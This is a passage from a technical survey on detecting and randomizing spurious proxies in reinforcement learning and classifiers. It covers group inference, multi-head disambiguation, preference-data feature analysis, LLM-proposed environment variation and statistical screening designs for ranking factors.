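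$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

The upper condition requires that $Z$ provide no further information about the label once the stable features are known. The lower condition requires that each unstable feature be exposed by at least one grouping. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method to work.

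A simulator's logs might contain such a record. Suppose the floor matched the pill in 99% of levels from one version of the level generator and 80% of levels from the next. The pill's visible position gives the label perfectly in both versions, but the floor's reliability changes. The version number therefore satisfies both conditions for the floor. Comparing the versions would not reveal a poster as a proxy if it matched the pill equally often in both.

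In one experiment, the task was to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities, and gender was a proxy. The algorithm received labels for other attributes, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, but not for gender. With one such attribute, its worst-group accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for a method given everyone's gender. The kind of record matters as well as the number. In classifying land from satellite data, location worked better than climate, which itself helps predict the type of land and so breaks the upper condition.

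### Learning several rules and asking which is right

Another response to the limit is to learn more than one rule and ask a person to choose between them. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of training images of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could use either the animal or the background to tell the images apart, and labeling a single image of a cow in a desert would show which rule is right.

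Their network has a shared body and two or more output *heads*, each of which makes its own prediction. Training requires every head to predict the labels in the training data. It also requires the heads to make statistically independent predictions on a second set of examples, which come from the new setting and have no labels. For heads $i$ and $j$, the second requirement minimizes the mutual information

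$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

which is zero when one head's prediction reveals nothing about the other's. Disagreement alone would be a poor objective, because a head that always contradicts its neighbour uses the same feature in reverse.

Suppose the unlabelled levels in the pill maze pair floors and pill positions at random. If both heads follow the floor, they always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. If one follows the floor and the other follows the pill, their mutual information is zero, though both still fit the matched training levels perfectly.

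The algorithm chooses a head by getting labels for the unlabelled examples where the heads differ most. Lee and colleagues usually used 16. They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds where every training picture showed a bird against its usual background, so a preliminary classifier's mistakes would have been useless. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained models. With 4 labelled examples from the new setting, the method also did better than two alternatives that used 128.

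In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in training. When that pairing no longer held, existing methods did no better than guessing, while this one exceeded 75% accuracy. A person could choose the right head without any new labels, because an importance map showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

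No one has to suspect the background to use the method, but it needs some unlabelled pictures where the bird and background don't match. If all the unlabelled mazes had matched floors too, the floor rule and the pill rule would agree on every one of them. The number of heads also limits how many rules the method can offer. The method isn't always the best choice when the training data contains some exceptions. In recognizing blond hair, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for *Just Train Twice* with settings chosen using group labels.

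### Aligned AI's CoinRun claim

*Concept extrapolation* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Armstrong and colleagues claim to have solved the CoinRun problem with an algorithm called ACE, which belongs to the company Aligned AI. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then learned as follows:

1. It explored 50 levels with displaced coins, mainly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward information there.
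2. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.
3. A person looked at an image that scored highly under each candidate and chose the coin.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with displaced coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

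The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A more cautious version skipped the human choice, maximized the average of the two functions, and got the coin in 65.42%. In the level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

The evidence for this claim is much thinner than for *Diversify and Disambiguate*. The paper doesn't explain how ACE generates its two functions, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The paper gives one success rate per agent and doesn't report how much the rates vary between training runs. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the paper doesn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how much of that is due to the difficulty of the game. Fortune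 (2023) reported the claim and cited Rebecca Gorman, who runs the company and is an author of the paper, as saying that ACE is much better at avoiding spurious connections.

ACE also needs levels where the coin has moved, though it doesn't need rewards from them. A designer who thought to make such levels could usually have moved the coin during training and provided the true reward. ACE would be more useful if the levels came from deployment, where a reward may be unavailable.

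### Named features in preference data

Some methods describe candidate proxies in words. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to preference data, in which people pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers train reward models on these choices, so any quirk in them can become a proxy for quality.

The method has three steps:

1. Convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair.
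2. Show a language model five pairs where a feature is strongly active and ask it to describe the difference. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method keeps only descriptions that match the feature's activity.
3. Estimate how much each feature affects which response people choose.

The last step fits

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma x),$$

where $y=1$ means that people chose the first response, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $x$ is the difference in length and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Including $x$ keeps the method from rediscovering that people like longer answers.

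Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. In one from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, responses that refused the request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, and responses with headings, lists or bold type were 19 points more likely to win. Annotators for another dataset, HH-RLHF, preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal. A developer who mixes the two datasets may therefore train on contradictory preferences.

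On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They matched at least one reason in 60.4% of annotators' written explanations, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples behind the dislike of refusals, they measured a 37% gain on a safety test with no loss in general performance.

This method can't find a preference for something that never differs between the two responses, such as formality when both responses in every pair are equally formal. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because their representation of meaning is unlikely to capture correctness. The features only correlate with people's choices, so they are candidate proxies until someone tests a model trained on the data.

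*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) generates a list of written principles that could explain a set of preferences, then has language models judge responses by those principles to see how well the principles fit the preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* studies preferences that come from language models rather than people. It compares several ways of extracting features and finds that sparse autoencoders give substantially more interpretable features than the other methods.

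### Screening data with a model's activations

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a language model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users. To screen a dataset, the researchers measure how much further its responses lie in a trait's direction than the model's own responses do. Before any training, this difference predicted which datasets would strengthen the trait, and it can also identify individual examples likely to do so.

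The method finds unexpected data linked to a trait, but the designer has to suspect the trait and name it first. It is therefore closer to testing a listed factor than to discovering a new one.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on such directions during training. Researchers extract directions from a model's activations, interpret them and select the unwanted ones. If $u$ is an unwanted direction of length 1, training replaces the activations $a$ with

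$$a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u,$$

so that the model can't use that direction while it learns. The researchers applied this to models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on a narrow task, and report about a tenfold reduction in such answers without any change to the training data. This could help when a designer can identify a proxy but can't vary it in the environment. It resembles removing the opponent from the Pong agents' input.

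### From a feature to an environment factor

These methods give the designer different outputs, and each requires information beyond the labelled training data or an assumption about that data.

| Method | What it adds | What the designer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice* and environment inference | The assumption that a preliminary model relies on the proxy | An error set or two inferred groups |
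| *ZIN* | Records such as time, place or software version | Groups where a feature's reliability changes |
| *Diversify and Disambiguate* and ACE | Unlabelled examples from a new setting, and a person's answer | Examples where the learned rules disagree |
| Sparse autoencoders on preference data | Concepts from pretrained language models, and a person's view of which are unwanted | A list of described features |
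| Persona vectors | A named trait and a model's existing representation of it | Datasets or examples that would strengthen the trait |

If the simulator records its factors, a program can help interpret an error set by dividing each factor's share of the error set by its share of the training data. In Waterbirds, this ratio was about 16 for waterbirds on land. In a pill maze where 2% of the levels have a mismatched floor and those levels make up 80% of the error set, the ratio would be 40, and the designer would know to examine the link between floor and pill.

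If the feature appears only in the images, someone has to recognize it, describe it and find the part of the generator that produces it. The designer can then test and randomize it like a feature found inside a pilot agent. For preference data, the equivalent of randomizing a proxy is collecting new pairs in which it no longer correlates with quality. Refusing, for example, is right for some requests and wrong for others, so the pairs would need to include both kinds of request.

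Some factors never vary in the training data, and searching that data cannot reveal them. The agent that kept collecting shields had trained only on 25-step episodes, so no error set could have contained a longer episode, and no log or autoencoder could have shown episode length varying. Unlabelled recordings of 200-step episodes might have exposed the problem if someone had collected them.

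## Language and generative models that propose what to vary

A language model might suggest varying a factor that never changes in the training data, such as the length of the shield-collecting agent's episodes, because the model has learned from text about many other games. Language and image generators could help a designer with three different jobs:

- choosing ranges for listed factors,
- naming factors that nobody has listed,
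- generating levels in which unlisted factors vary, even if nobody names them.

A system can do the first job very well without helping with unknown proxies at all.

### Choosing ranges for a robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used the language model GPT-4 to set up domain randomization for real robots. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, including safety instructions, and writes several reward functions. The method trains a policy with each one, reports the results to GPT-4 and asks for better versions.
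2. The method tests the best policy in altered simulations, changing one parameter at a time and leaving the others at their defaults. For each parameter, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these workable ranges, chooses which parameters to randomize and how widely, and explains each choice. It does this 16 times.
4. The method trains a new policy on each of the 16 sets of ranges.

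Step 2 tested gravity changes of up to 10 m/s² in either direction, and the policy still worked with changes of up to 1 m/s². In one of its answers, GPT-4 reduced that limit to 0.2 m/s², enough to represent minor slopes.

The researchers tested the policies on a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 m/s along a 5-metre track.

| Reward function | Randomization ranges | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean distance (m) |
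|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4 | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4 | The full workable ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| GPT-4 | Random choices within the workable ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, without step 2 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The average across all 16 policies is the fairer figure, because the researchers could identify the best one only by trying them all on the robot. With the same reward function, GPT-4's ranges gave a higher average speed than the human ranges. But when GPT-4 chose ranges without the simulated tests, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero. Ma and colleagues take this failure as evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorized the published human ranges.

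In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The best policy turned it by 9.39 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The average policy turned it by 4.67 radians but held the cube for only 16.3 seconds, while the human design never dropped it.

The simulator exposed 13 parameters for the running task, such as friction, added mass and motor strength, and GPT-4 could choose only among those. In the answer printed in the paper, GPT-4 gave ranges for all 13.

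In a third task, the robot walked on a yoga ball, but the ball's softness, an important factor, could not be randomized because the simulator treated the ball as rigid. The researchers noticed this and told GPT-4, which chose wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounciness instead. The robot stayed on the real ball for about 15 seconds on average, so the substitute worked reasonably well for a physical mismatch that people had already spotted.

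Step 2 could also make proxies harder to find, much as ADR could by keeping a range too small. If the first policy follows a proxy, it fails in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and the method could exclude those levels as unworkable along with impossible friction values.

### Naming factors by editing captions

The clearest example of the second job comes from image classification. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, looked for weaknesses in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method works through captions:

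1. A captioning model describes a photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image, such as photograph or painting.
3. A filter removes changes that are too close in meaning to the photograph's label. If the label is "dog", the method must not turn the dog into a cat.
4. An image generator edits the photograph to fit the new caption, and another filter discards poor edits.
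5. The classifier labels both versions.

Prabhu and colleagues chose the five types of change, and the language model proposed specific changes within each type. The researchers then grouped similar edits to see which affected each label most. One classifier recognized a dog sled pulled by huskies but not one pulled by schnauzers. Nobody had listed dog breed as a factor, and the researchers argue that tests on existing photographs would not have revealed its effect. The method also showed that the classifier relied on background colour to recognize howler monkeys, a problem other researchers had already noticed.

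The edits lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Regenerating the photographs without any edit hardly changed accuracy, so the image generator alone didn't cause the drop. But bad edits might have caused some of it. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 images and judged that the original label still fit 95% of them. If the label is wrong for 5% of the images, even a perfect classifier would lose about 5 points. The average drop is therefore weaker evidence than a specific finding like the one about dog breed, which anyone can check with real photographs.

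The method can only change what the caption mentions. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss changes that are hard to put into words. An agent could easily rely on a feature of this kind, such as a faint texture or the timing of a sound.

### The empty plates

An image generator may also make changes that nobody requested. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of the plates. The classifier could have relied on finding plates indoors or on tables, but the generator may also have changed more than the setting.

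But Stable Diffusion nearly always generated empty plates, while those in ImageNet usually have food on them. The researchers therefore used the training photographs to train an artificial word for each ImageNet label, so that the generated plates looked like ImageNet plates. The classifier then recognized 90% of ordinary plates and 75% of those in the grass. When they generated empty plates with the same method, accuracy fell to 6%. Photographs of real plates confirmed that the missing food was the main problem.

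Here a person named the change, and the software only carried it out. A filter checked that each image fit two captions, one for the object and one for the change, and 80.3% of the images set in grass passed. An empty plate in the grass fits both captions, so this filter would probably not have caught the mistake.

The mistake was still useful because it exposed the classifier's reliance on food, which nobody had asked about. The corrected generator would have hidden that reliance by putting food on every plate. A generator that closely matches the training data lets a designer test one change at a time, but it also preserves correlations the designer hasn't noticed. A looser generator breaks some of those correlations without indicating which ones. A designer could use both and investigate where their results differ, as the results did for plates in the grass.

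### Writing environments as code

An edited photograph can test a single decision, but an agent needs a whole level to act in, which a language model can write as a program. In principle this does the third job, because a program can vary factors that no parameter list contains.

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4o to write programs that generate obstacle courses for a four-legged robot. Each program sets the height of the ground at every point and the positions of eight goals that the robot must reach in order. The method first checks that the program runs, that nothing is taller than 3 metres and that the height never differs by more than 0.8 metres between goals. Slightly more than half of the programs passed.

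Training provides a further check on the courses. Eight agents train in parallel on different courses, and the method keeps the agent that does best across all the courses generated so far. GPT-4o then uses that agent's results to rewrite the courses, making a course harder if the agent reached over 80% of the goals and easier if it reached under 20%.

After five rounds, the best agent reached nearly two more goals on average than an agent trained on human-designed courses, when tested on 20 kinds of simulated course that GPT-4o had not been shown. On a real robot, the best agent also climbed higher boxes and jumped wider gaps. Agents trained on courses chosen only for their diversity did worse, so variety alone didn't account for the result.

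These results measure skill. The experiment did not look for proxies, but the programs contain some possible ones. The robot always starts at the same spot on a 12 × 4 metre course. Each point on the ground has only one height, so no course can include a tunnel or an overhang. In the example course that the researchers gave GPT-4o, the goals on the obstacles are roughly in the centre of each platform, and in the GPT-4o course that the paper prints, they are roughly in the centre of each ramp. "Go to the middle of the next obstacle" would do about as well as "go to the next goal" on both courses. There is no sign that the robot learned this rule, but the two courses show how a language model can copy a correlation from a single example.

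*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets a language model invent the task as well. The model describes a new task in words, then writes code for the world, the reward, the conditions for ending an episode and a test of success. It gets up to five tries to fix code that doesn't run. A language model then judges whether the task is interestingly different from similar earlier ones. If so, an agent trains on it, and the success test determines whether the agent has learned it. Fifty people judged the same agent attempts and agreed with the test 72.7% of the time.

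In one long run without any agents, the system started from three simple tasks and added moving platforms, buttons and levers. It also varied the time limit without anyone having to list it as a factor, allowing three minutes to fetch an object in one task and five in another. Time limits are the kind of factor that mattered for the shield-collecting agent.

This variation might not prevent a proxy, though. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task, so an agent trained on a three-minute task would not practise the five-minute one. They do not claim that their agents generalize across tasks.

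The check for interesting tasks could also reject useful levels. Faldor and colleagues mention kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions as an example of tasks that an agent can learn but that aren't meaningful. For someone worried about proxies, though, moving the goal is target randomization. In CoinRun, a level that differed from earlier ones only in the coin's position might look too similar to keep.

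### Generating scenes with a world model

A *world model* is a network that learns from recordings to predict what an agent would observe after each action. Faldor and colleagues cite Bruce and colleagues, who trained a world model to generate game environments but did not train agents in them. Such a model could vary anything that varies in its recordings, even if no simulator has a setting for it.

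Using a world model against proxies poses two difficulties. A simulator tracks where the coin is, but a world model that produces only images doesn't, so something else has to decide when the agent has earned a reward. The world model also learns the correlations in its recordings. If it were trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where coins appear only beside the end wall, a request for a coin in the middle of a level might produce a wall there too, so the coin and wall would still appear together.

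### A worked example in CoinRun

Suppose a designer gives a language model this description:

> The agent should collect the coin, which is the only source of reward. The agent starts at the left end of the level, and the coin lies beside the wall at the right end. Terrain, monsters and pits change from level to level. List everything that stays the same in every level or always accompanies the coin. For each item, propose a change that still lets the agent collect the coin.

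Every proposal should pass four checks before the designer uses it:

1. The program runs and produces a level.
2. A path-finding program or a person can still reach the coin.
3. The reward still comes from the coin, wherever it is.
4. A comparison with the original level shows no changes other than the proposed one and whatever it requires.

The fourth check would have caught the empty plates. It's much easier with a simulator, which can list every object, than with generated images.

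The designer can then run a pilot agent in the levels that pass. The table shows proposals a model might make, and whether each would expose an agent that moves right or one that stops at the first tall wall.

| Proposed change | Can the agent still get the coin? | Exposes "move right"? | Exposes "go to the tall wall"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | Yes | No | No |
| Mirror image of the level | Yes | Yes | No |
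| Extra tall wall halfway, with steps over it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coin in a random reachable place | Yes | Often | Often |
| Coin high above the ground, out of reach | No | Rejected | Rejected |

"Often" is the right word for a random coin because an agent can pick it up by accident.

This example overstates the language model's ability for two reasons. The description states that the coin lies beside the wall at the right end, and anyone who thought to include that detail has nearly found the factor already. The experiments with displaced coins are also well known, so a recent model's training data may include accounts of them. A fair test would need an environment whose proxy nobody has written about.

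The designer could avoid the first problem by giving the model the level generator's source code. That code contains an instruction that places the coin at the end, even if no one has thought about it. The model could list every fixed value in the code, which would include the 25-step limit in the game with shields. The list would depend much less on what people find worth mentioning. This approach wouldn't help with a restaurant-booking assistant, because no program contains the fact that people currently like to meet in person.

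### Blind spots shared with people

Language models learn mostly from what people write, and people seldom write about things that never change. Before 2020, few people would have listed "restaurants are safe to visit" as a condition that an assistant might rely on. A model trained on their text could easily have left it out too.

Suppose 100 factors matter in some environment, and a designer and a language model each list 80 of them. If the model lists 16 of the 20 factors the designer missed, only 4 are missing from both lists. If it misses the same 20 as the designer, all 20 are still missing. The model lists 80 factors in both cases, so a useful evaluation would measure how many of the designer's omissions it finds.

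Asking a language model repeatedly helps only with factors it can name. As with rare proxies in pilot agents, a factor that appears in 1% of independent answers takes about 300 answers to find with 95% probability. Using a second language model to judge the answers may not help either, since it probably learned from much the same text and could dismiss the same unusual suggestions.

Faldor and colleagues concede that their system may produce environments similar to those in the language model's training data, though they searched online and did not find the same ones. They suggest that a growing archive of earlier tasks could lead the model beyond what people have already described, but leave this for future research.

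A related problem is that image generators can turn one requested change into several. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed their apparent race. If a classifier's output then changed, the designer would not know which change was responsible. Training on such images could turn the generator's stereotypes into new proxies.

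### Why cheap proposals can still help

A language model can fill gaps in a particular designer's knowledge even if it shares the blind spots of people in general. A roboticist may know a great deal about friction and little about how game levels work, while the model's training data covers both. The model can also go through several hundred fixed values in a program, a task that would bore a person.

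The proposals are also cheap. Liang and colleagues' obstacle-course experiment cost about $15 in GPT-4o fees. If each of the eight agents used ten courses in each of the five rounds, the experiment used 400 courses, at about 4 cents each. At that price, the 300 answers needed to find a factor with a 1% chance of appearing would cost about $12.

Most of those answers would be repeats or irrelevant, but a bad proposal does little harm if the checks reject it. A proposal can also be useful for the wrong reason, as the empty plates were. Training takes far more computation than proposing factors. In the obstacle-course experiment, training the robots took eight graphics processors about 24 hours, so a designer can generate far more factors than they can train on.

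## Ranking candidate factors under a limited budget

A designer who collects candidate factors from pilot agents, training data and language models may end up with hundreds. Varying them all takes more computation and can make the agent worse at its task.

### What excess randomization costs

In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart while the background colour, which was irrelevant to the task, changed between episodes. Agents trained on an eighth of all possible colours learned more slowly than agents trained only on a white background, and agents trained on half of all colours ended up performing worse. Their returns also varied widely from one colour to another. In a car-racing game where part of the background could take any colour, the randomized agents failed to learn.

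Much of this cost seems to come from learning a separate response to each colour. Slaoui and colleagues avoided it by training on a single background and adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(s) - f(\phi(s))\|^2.$$

Here $s$ is an image, $\phi(s)$ is the same image with another background colour, and $f$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. Like the extra objective that Mozifian and colleagues used, the penalty pushes the network to represent both images alike. Agents trained with it learned as fast as agents trained on a white background and handled other colours well. The same penalty could probably teach an agent in the pill maze to ignore the floor, but the designer would first have to suspect that the agent might rely on it.

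Too little variation in physical factors can be worse than too much. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compares three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.27 m/s with wide ranges and 0.20 m/s with ranges in between. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained under very different physical conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so move cautiously even on the standard robot. This caution may bring no benefit, since *Physical AI* warns that overly broad ranges can leave the failures seen in deployment unfixed.

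Modest randomization can reduce training performance only slightly. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a drone that balances a pendulum in simulation. Varying the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% lowered the average return in training from 428 to 398, but raised the average return on 1,000 randomized test episodes from 440 to 643.

The choice of factors matters as well as the width of their ranges. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) removed groups of randomized factors one at a time. Success in simulation fell below 70% without variation in the soil or in the obstacle's properties, and to about 80% without variation in the camera. The obstacle is the excavator's target, so varying its starting position is target randomization, although the study classes that position as irrelevant to the task. The study seems to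 have randomized it throughout, so these comparisons don't show how much that contributed.

A designer can't try every selection of factors, since 64 candidates allow $2^{64}$ selections, or about 18 billion billion. Comparing even a short list of options on real hardware takes a long time. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm to grasp a cube under 20 randomization settings, with three seeds for each. Testing one policy on the real arm took 60 to 75 minutes, and they ran over 130 hours of these tests.

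### Four questions that decide priority

For each candidate factor, a designer can ask:

1. Does the agent track the factor?
2. Will the factor's link with the intended goal break in deployment?
3. How bad would the result be?
4. Can the factor vary without changing the task?

The last question decides whether a factor is eligible at all, because a change that alters the task can teach the agent something false. The other three give a score for ranking the eligible factors. If $t$ is the probability that the agent tracks the factor, $b$ the probability that the link breaks, $h$ the harm if both happen and $c$ the cost of randomizing the factor, the score is

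$$\frac{t \times b \times h}{c}.$$

The numerator is the expected harm that randomization could prevent, assuming that it works and that $t$ and $b$ are independent.

Suppose a robot learns in simulation to fetch a particular medicine. In training, the bottle always stands on the top shelf, has a red label and is brightly lit. The designer rates the harm of fetching the wrong medicine at 10 and the harm of failing to find the bottle at 2, and measures computing time in days. All the numbers are invented.

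| Factor | Tracks it ($t$) | Link breaks ($b$) | Harm ($h$) | Cost ($c$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle's shelf | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Label colour | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Lighting | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The designer should therefore vary the shelf first, then the label, then the lighting. But the 0.3 for the label is a guess at the probability that a supplier will change its packaging. If this probability is an unknown $b$, the label's score is $4b$, which could range from 0 to 4. The label comes first if $b$ is above 0.5 and last if $b$ is below 0.2. The designer might be able to settle this by calling the supplier, but not by doing more training runs.

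The fourth question could also remove the label from the list. If the pharmacy uses red labels to identify this medicine, randomizing the colour would train the robot to ignore information it needs.

Ranking by score can waste part of a fixed budget. With 2.5 days available, the designer would choose the shelf, find that the label no longer fits, and add the lighting. These two would prevent an expected harm of 2.4. The label and the lighting together would take exactly 2.5 days and prevent 2.8. With only a few candidates, the designer can easily compare all the combinations that fit.

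The score also undervalues moving the bottle, because randomizing the target's position helps counter unnoticed proxies, not only the shelf. This is a good reason to move the target first whenever possible.

A low score isn't a permanent reason to leave a factor out, since a retrained robot may switch to a new proxy.

### Testing factors in groups

Perturbation tests can replace the guess for $t$ with a measurement, but testing hundreds of factors separately is slow. Statisticians have long dealt with this problem by running *screening experiments* to find the few inputs that substantially affect an outcome. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, trace group screening back to testing pooled blood samples. If a pooled sample is free of a disease, nobody in that group needs a separate test.

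Suppose there are 64 candidate factors and exactly one affects a trained agent. Testing them one at a time takes up to 64 tests, plus one in unchanged levels for comparison. The designer can instead change 32 factors together. If the agent's behaviour changes, the factor is among those 32; otherwise it is among the rest. Halving the remaining candidates this way six times identifies the factor.

Sequential bifurcation, which Bettonvil (1989) compares to binary search, can find more than one important factor. It starts with one run with no factors changed and one with all of them changed, then splits every group that has an effect in half. Each split needs one new run, because subtracting the results of neighbouring runs gives the effect of each half. The method saves more runs when fewer factors matter.

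| Factors that matter, out of 64 | Runs, one at a time | Runs, sequential bifurcation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 8 |
| 8, spread as evenly as possible | 65 | 33 |
| 64 | 65 | 65 |

(For an agent, each run means testing it on enough levels to measure its behaviour reliably.)

Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003), in *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, applied the method to a simulated supply chain for the telecoms company Ericsson. The simulation had 92 factors, and one run took 40 minutes. The chain cost about 4.0 million a week with every factor at its low value and 34.0 million with every factor at its high value. Raising only the first 79 factors brought the cost to 9.3 million, so most of the increase came from the other 13. After 21 combinations of settings, each run five times, the researchers had a shortlist of 11 factors. The method had found the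 most important one, demand for a fast-selling product, after ten steps. It also gives an upper limit for the effect of every factor still in a group, which is useful if the budget runs out early.

### When groups hide a factor

Kleijnen and colleagues assume they know the direction of every effect, since otherwise effects in the same group might cancel. In a game, dimmer lighting might lower an agent's score by 10 points and slower monsters might raise it by 10. A test that changed both would show no difference, so the designer would discard two factors that matter.

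In the pill maze, two changes that each make the agent fail can cancel out when made together. An agent that follows the floor fails if the designer only moves the pill to the other arm or only lays the other type of floor. If the designer does both, the floor and pill match again and the agent succeeds. A designer who records only success could therefore miss the agent's reliance on the floor. Recording which arm the agent chooses would avoid this mistake, because the choice switches whenever the floor does, wherever the pill is.

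Testing factors in groups can also miss a cue when only a combination of factors matters. For example, the earlier agent follows the floor and falls back on the poster if the floor is bare concrete. Changing all 64 factors would reduce its success to 50%, but if the floor and the poster land in different halves, changing either half alone has no effect. Sequential bifurcation keeps one half changed while it splits the other, so it would find only one of the two cues.

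Testing one factor at a time would miss both. A better design for this agent changes each factor in half of the runs, in varied combinations. Woods and Lewis describe a *Plackett–Burman design*, which covers 11 factors in 12 runs, with every pair of factors changing together in three of them. If the other nine factors have no effect, this agent would average 75% in the runs with a concrete floor and 100% in the rest. The same goes for the poster, so the results would reveal both cues. But such a design for 64 factors needs 68 runs, so it takes no fewer runs than testing each factor separately.

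Supersaturated designs use fewer runs than factors, for instance 12 runs for 21 factors. Woods and Lewis report that these designs work when few factors matter and those factors have large effects. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) describes a method that works in rounds, dropping the factors that seem least important after each, and gives an example with 80 factors, five of which matter.

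Many screening methods assume *strong heredity*, meaning that a combination of factors can matter only if each factor also matters on its own, averaged over the settings of the others. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still makes this assumption, although Woods and Lewis cite evidence from industrial experiments that it can fail. If the outcome is success, the assumption fails for the agent that follows the floor. Averaged over both positions of the pill, that agent succeeds half the time on either floor, so the floor seems not to matter, even though success depends on the combination of floor and pill position.

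Changing dozens of factors at once may also simply confuse the agent. Smaller groups are safer, though they need more runs.

### Estimating which simulator parameters matter

Roboticists have automated part of this choice for the gap between simulation and reality. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Went Wrong?*, note that one popular simulator exposes over 400 parameters, and that people usually pick which to adjust case by case. Their method, COMPASS, works as follows:

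1. Run a policy on the real robot and record how the objects move.
2. Run it in simulations with many different parameter values, and measure how far each object's path departs from the real one.
3. Train a network to predict these differences from the parameters and the robot's actions.
4. Stop randomizing the parameters that have no apparent influence, and adjust the others to shrink the predicted difference.
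5. Retrain the policy in the adjusted simulator, and repeat.

The network in the third step contains a *causal graph*, a table of possible links between each parameter and each object's path. If $\epsilon$ stands for the parameters, $a$ for the actions, $d$ for the measured differences and $\psi$ for the strengths of the links, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|f(\epsilon^m, a^m; \psi) - d^m\big\|^2 + \lambda\|\psi\|_p^p.$$

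The first term rewards accurate predictions over $M$ examples, and the second removes links that contribute little.

Huang and colleagues tested COMPASS on a small air-hockey table, where a robot arm had to hit one puck into another so that the second bounced off a wall, missed an obstacle and reached a goal. When a second simulation stood in for the real table, COMPASS identified eight of the 64 parameters as mattering. On the real table, they varied the speed of the fan that floats the pucks. Policies from the unadjusted simulator succeeded in 0% of attempts at low fan speed and 20% at high speed. An earlier method for estimating parameters raised these rates to 39% and 47%, and COMPASS raised them to 80% and 75%.

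COMPASS finds the parameters that affect how objects move, which is different from finding proxies. If sand and grass in the pill maze look different but are equally easy to walk on, the floor doesn't change where a given sequence of actions takes the agent. COMPASS would then stop randomizing the floor, even if the agent was using it as a proxy.

COMPASS's results also depend on what happened in the recordings. It kept only the right-hand wall of the air-hockey table's four walls, because the pucks rarely hit the other three hard. That was correct for those shots, but another wall could matter for a different shot.

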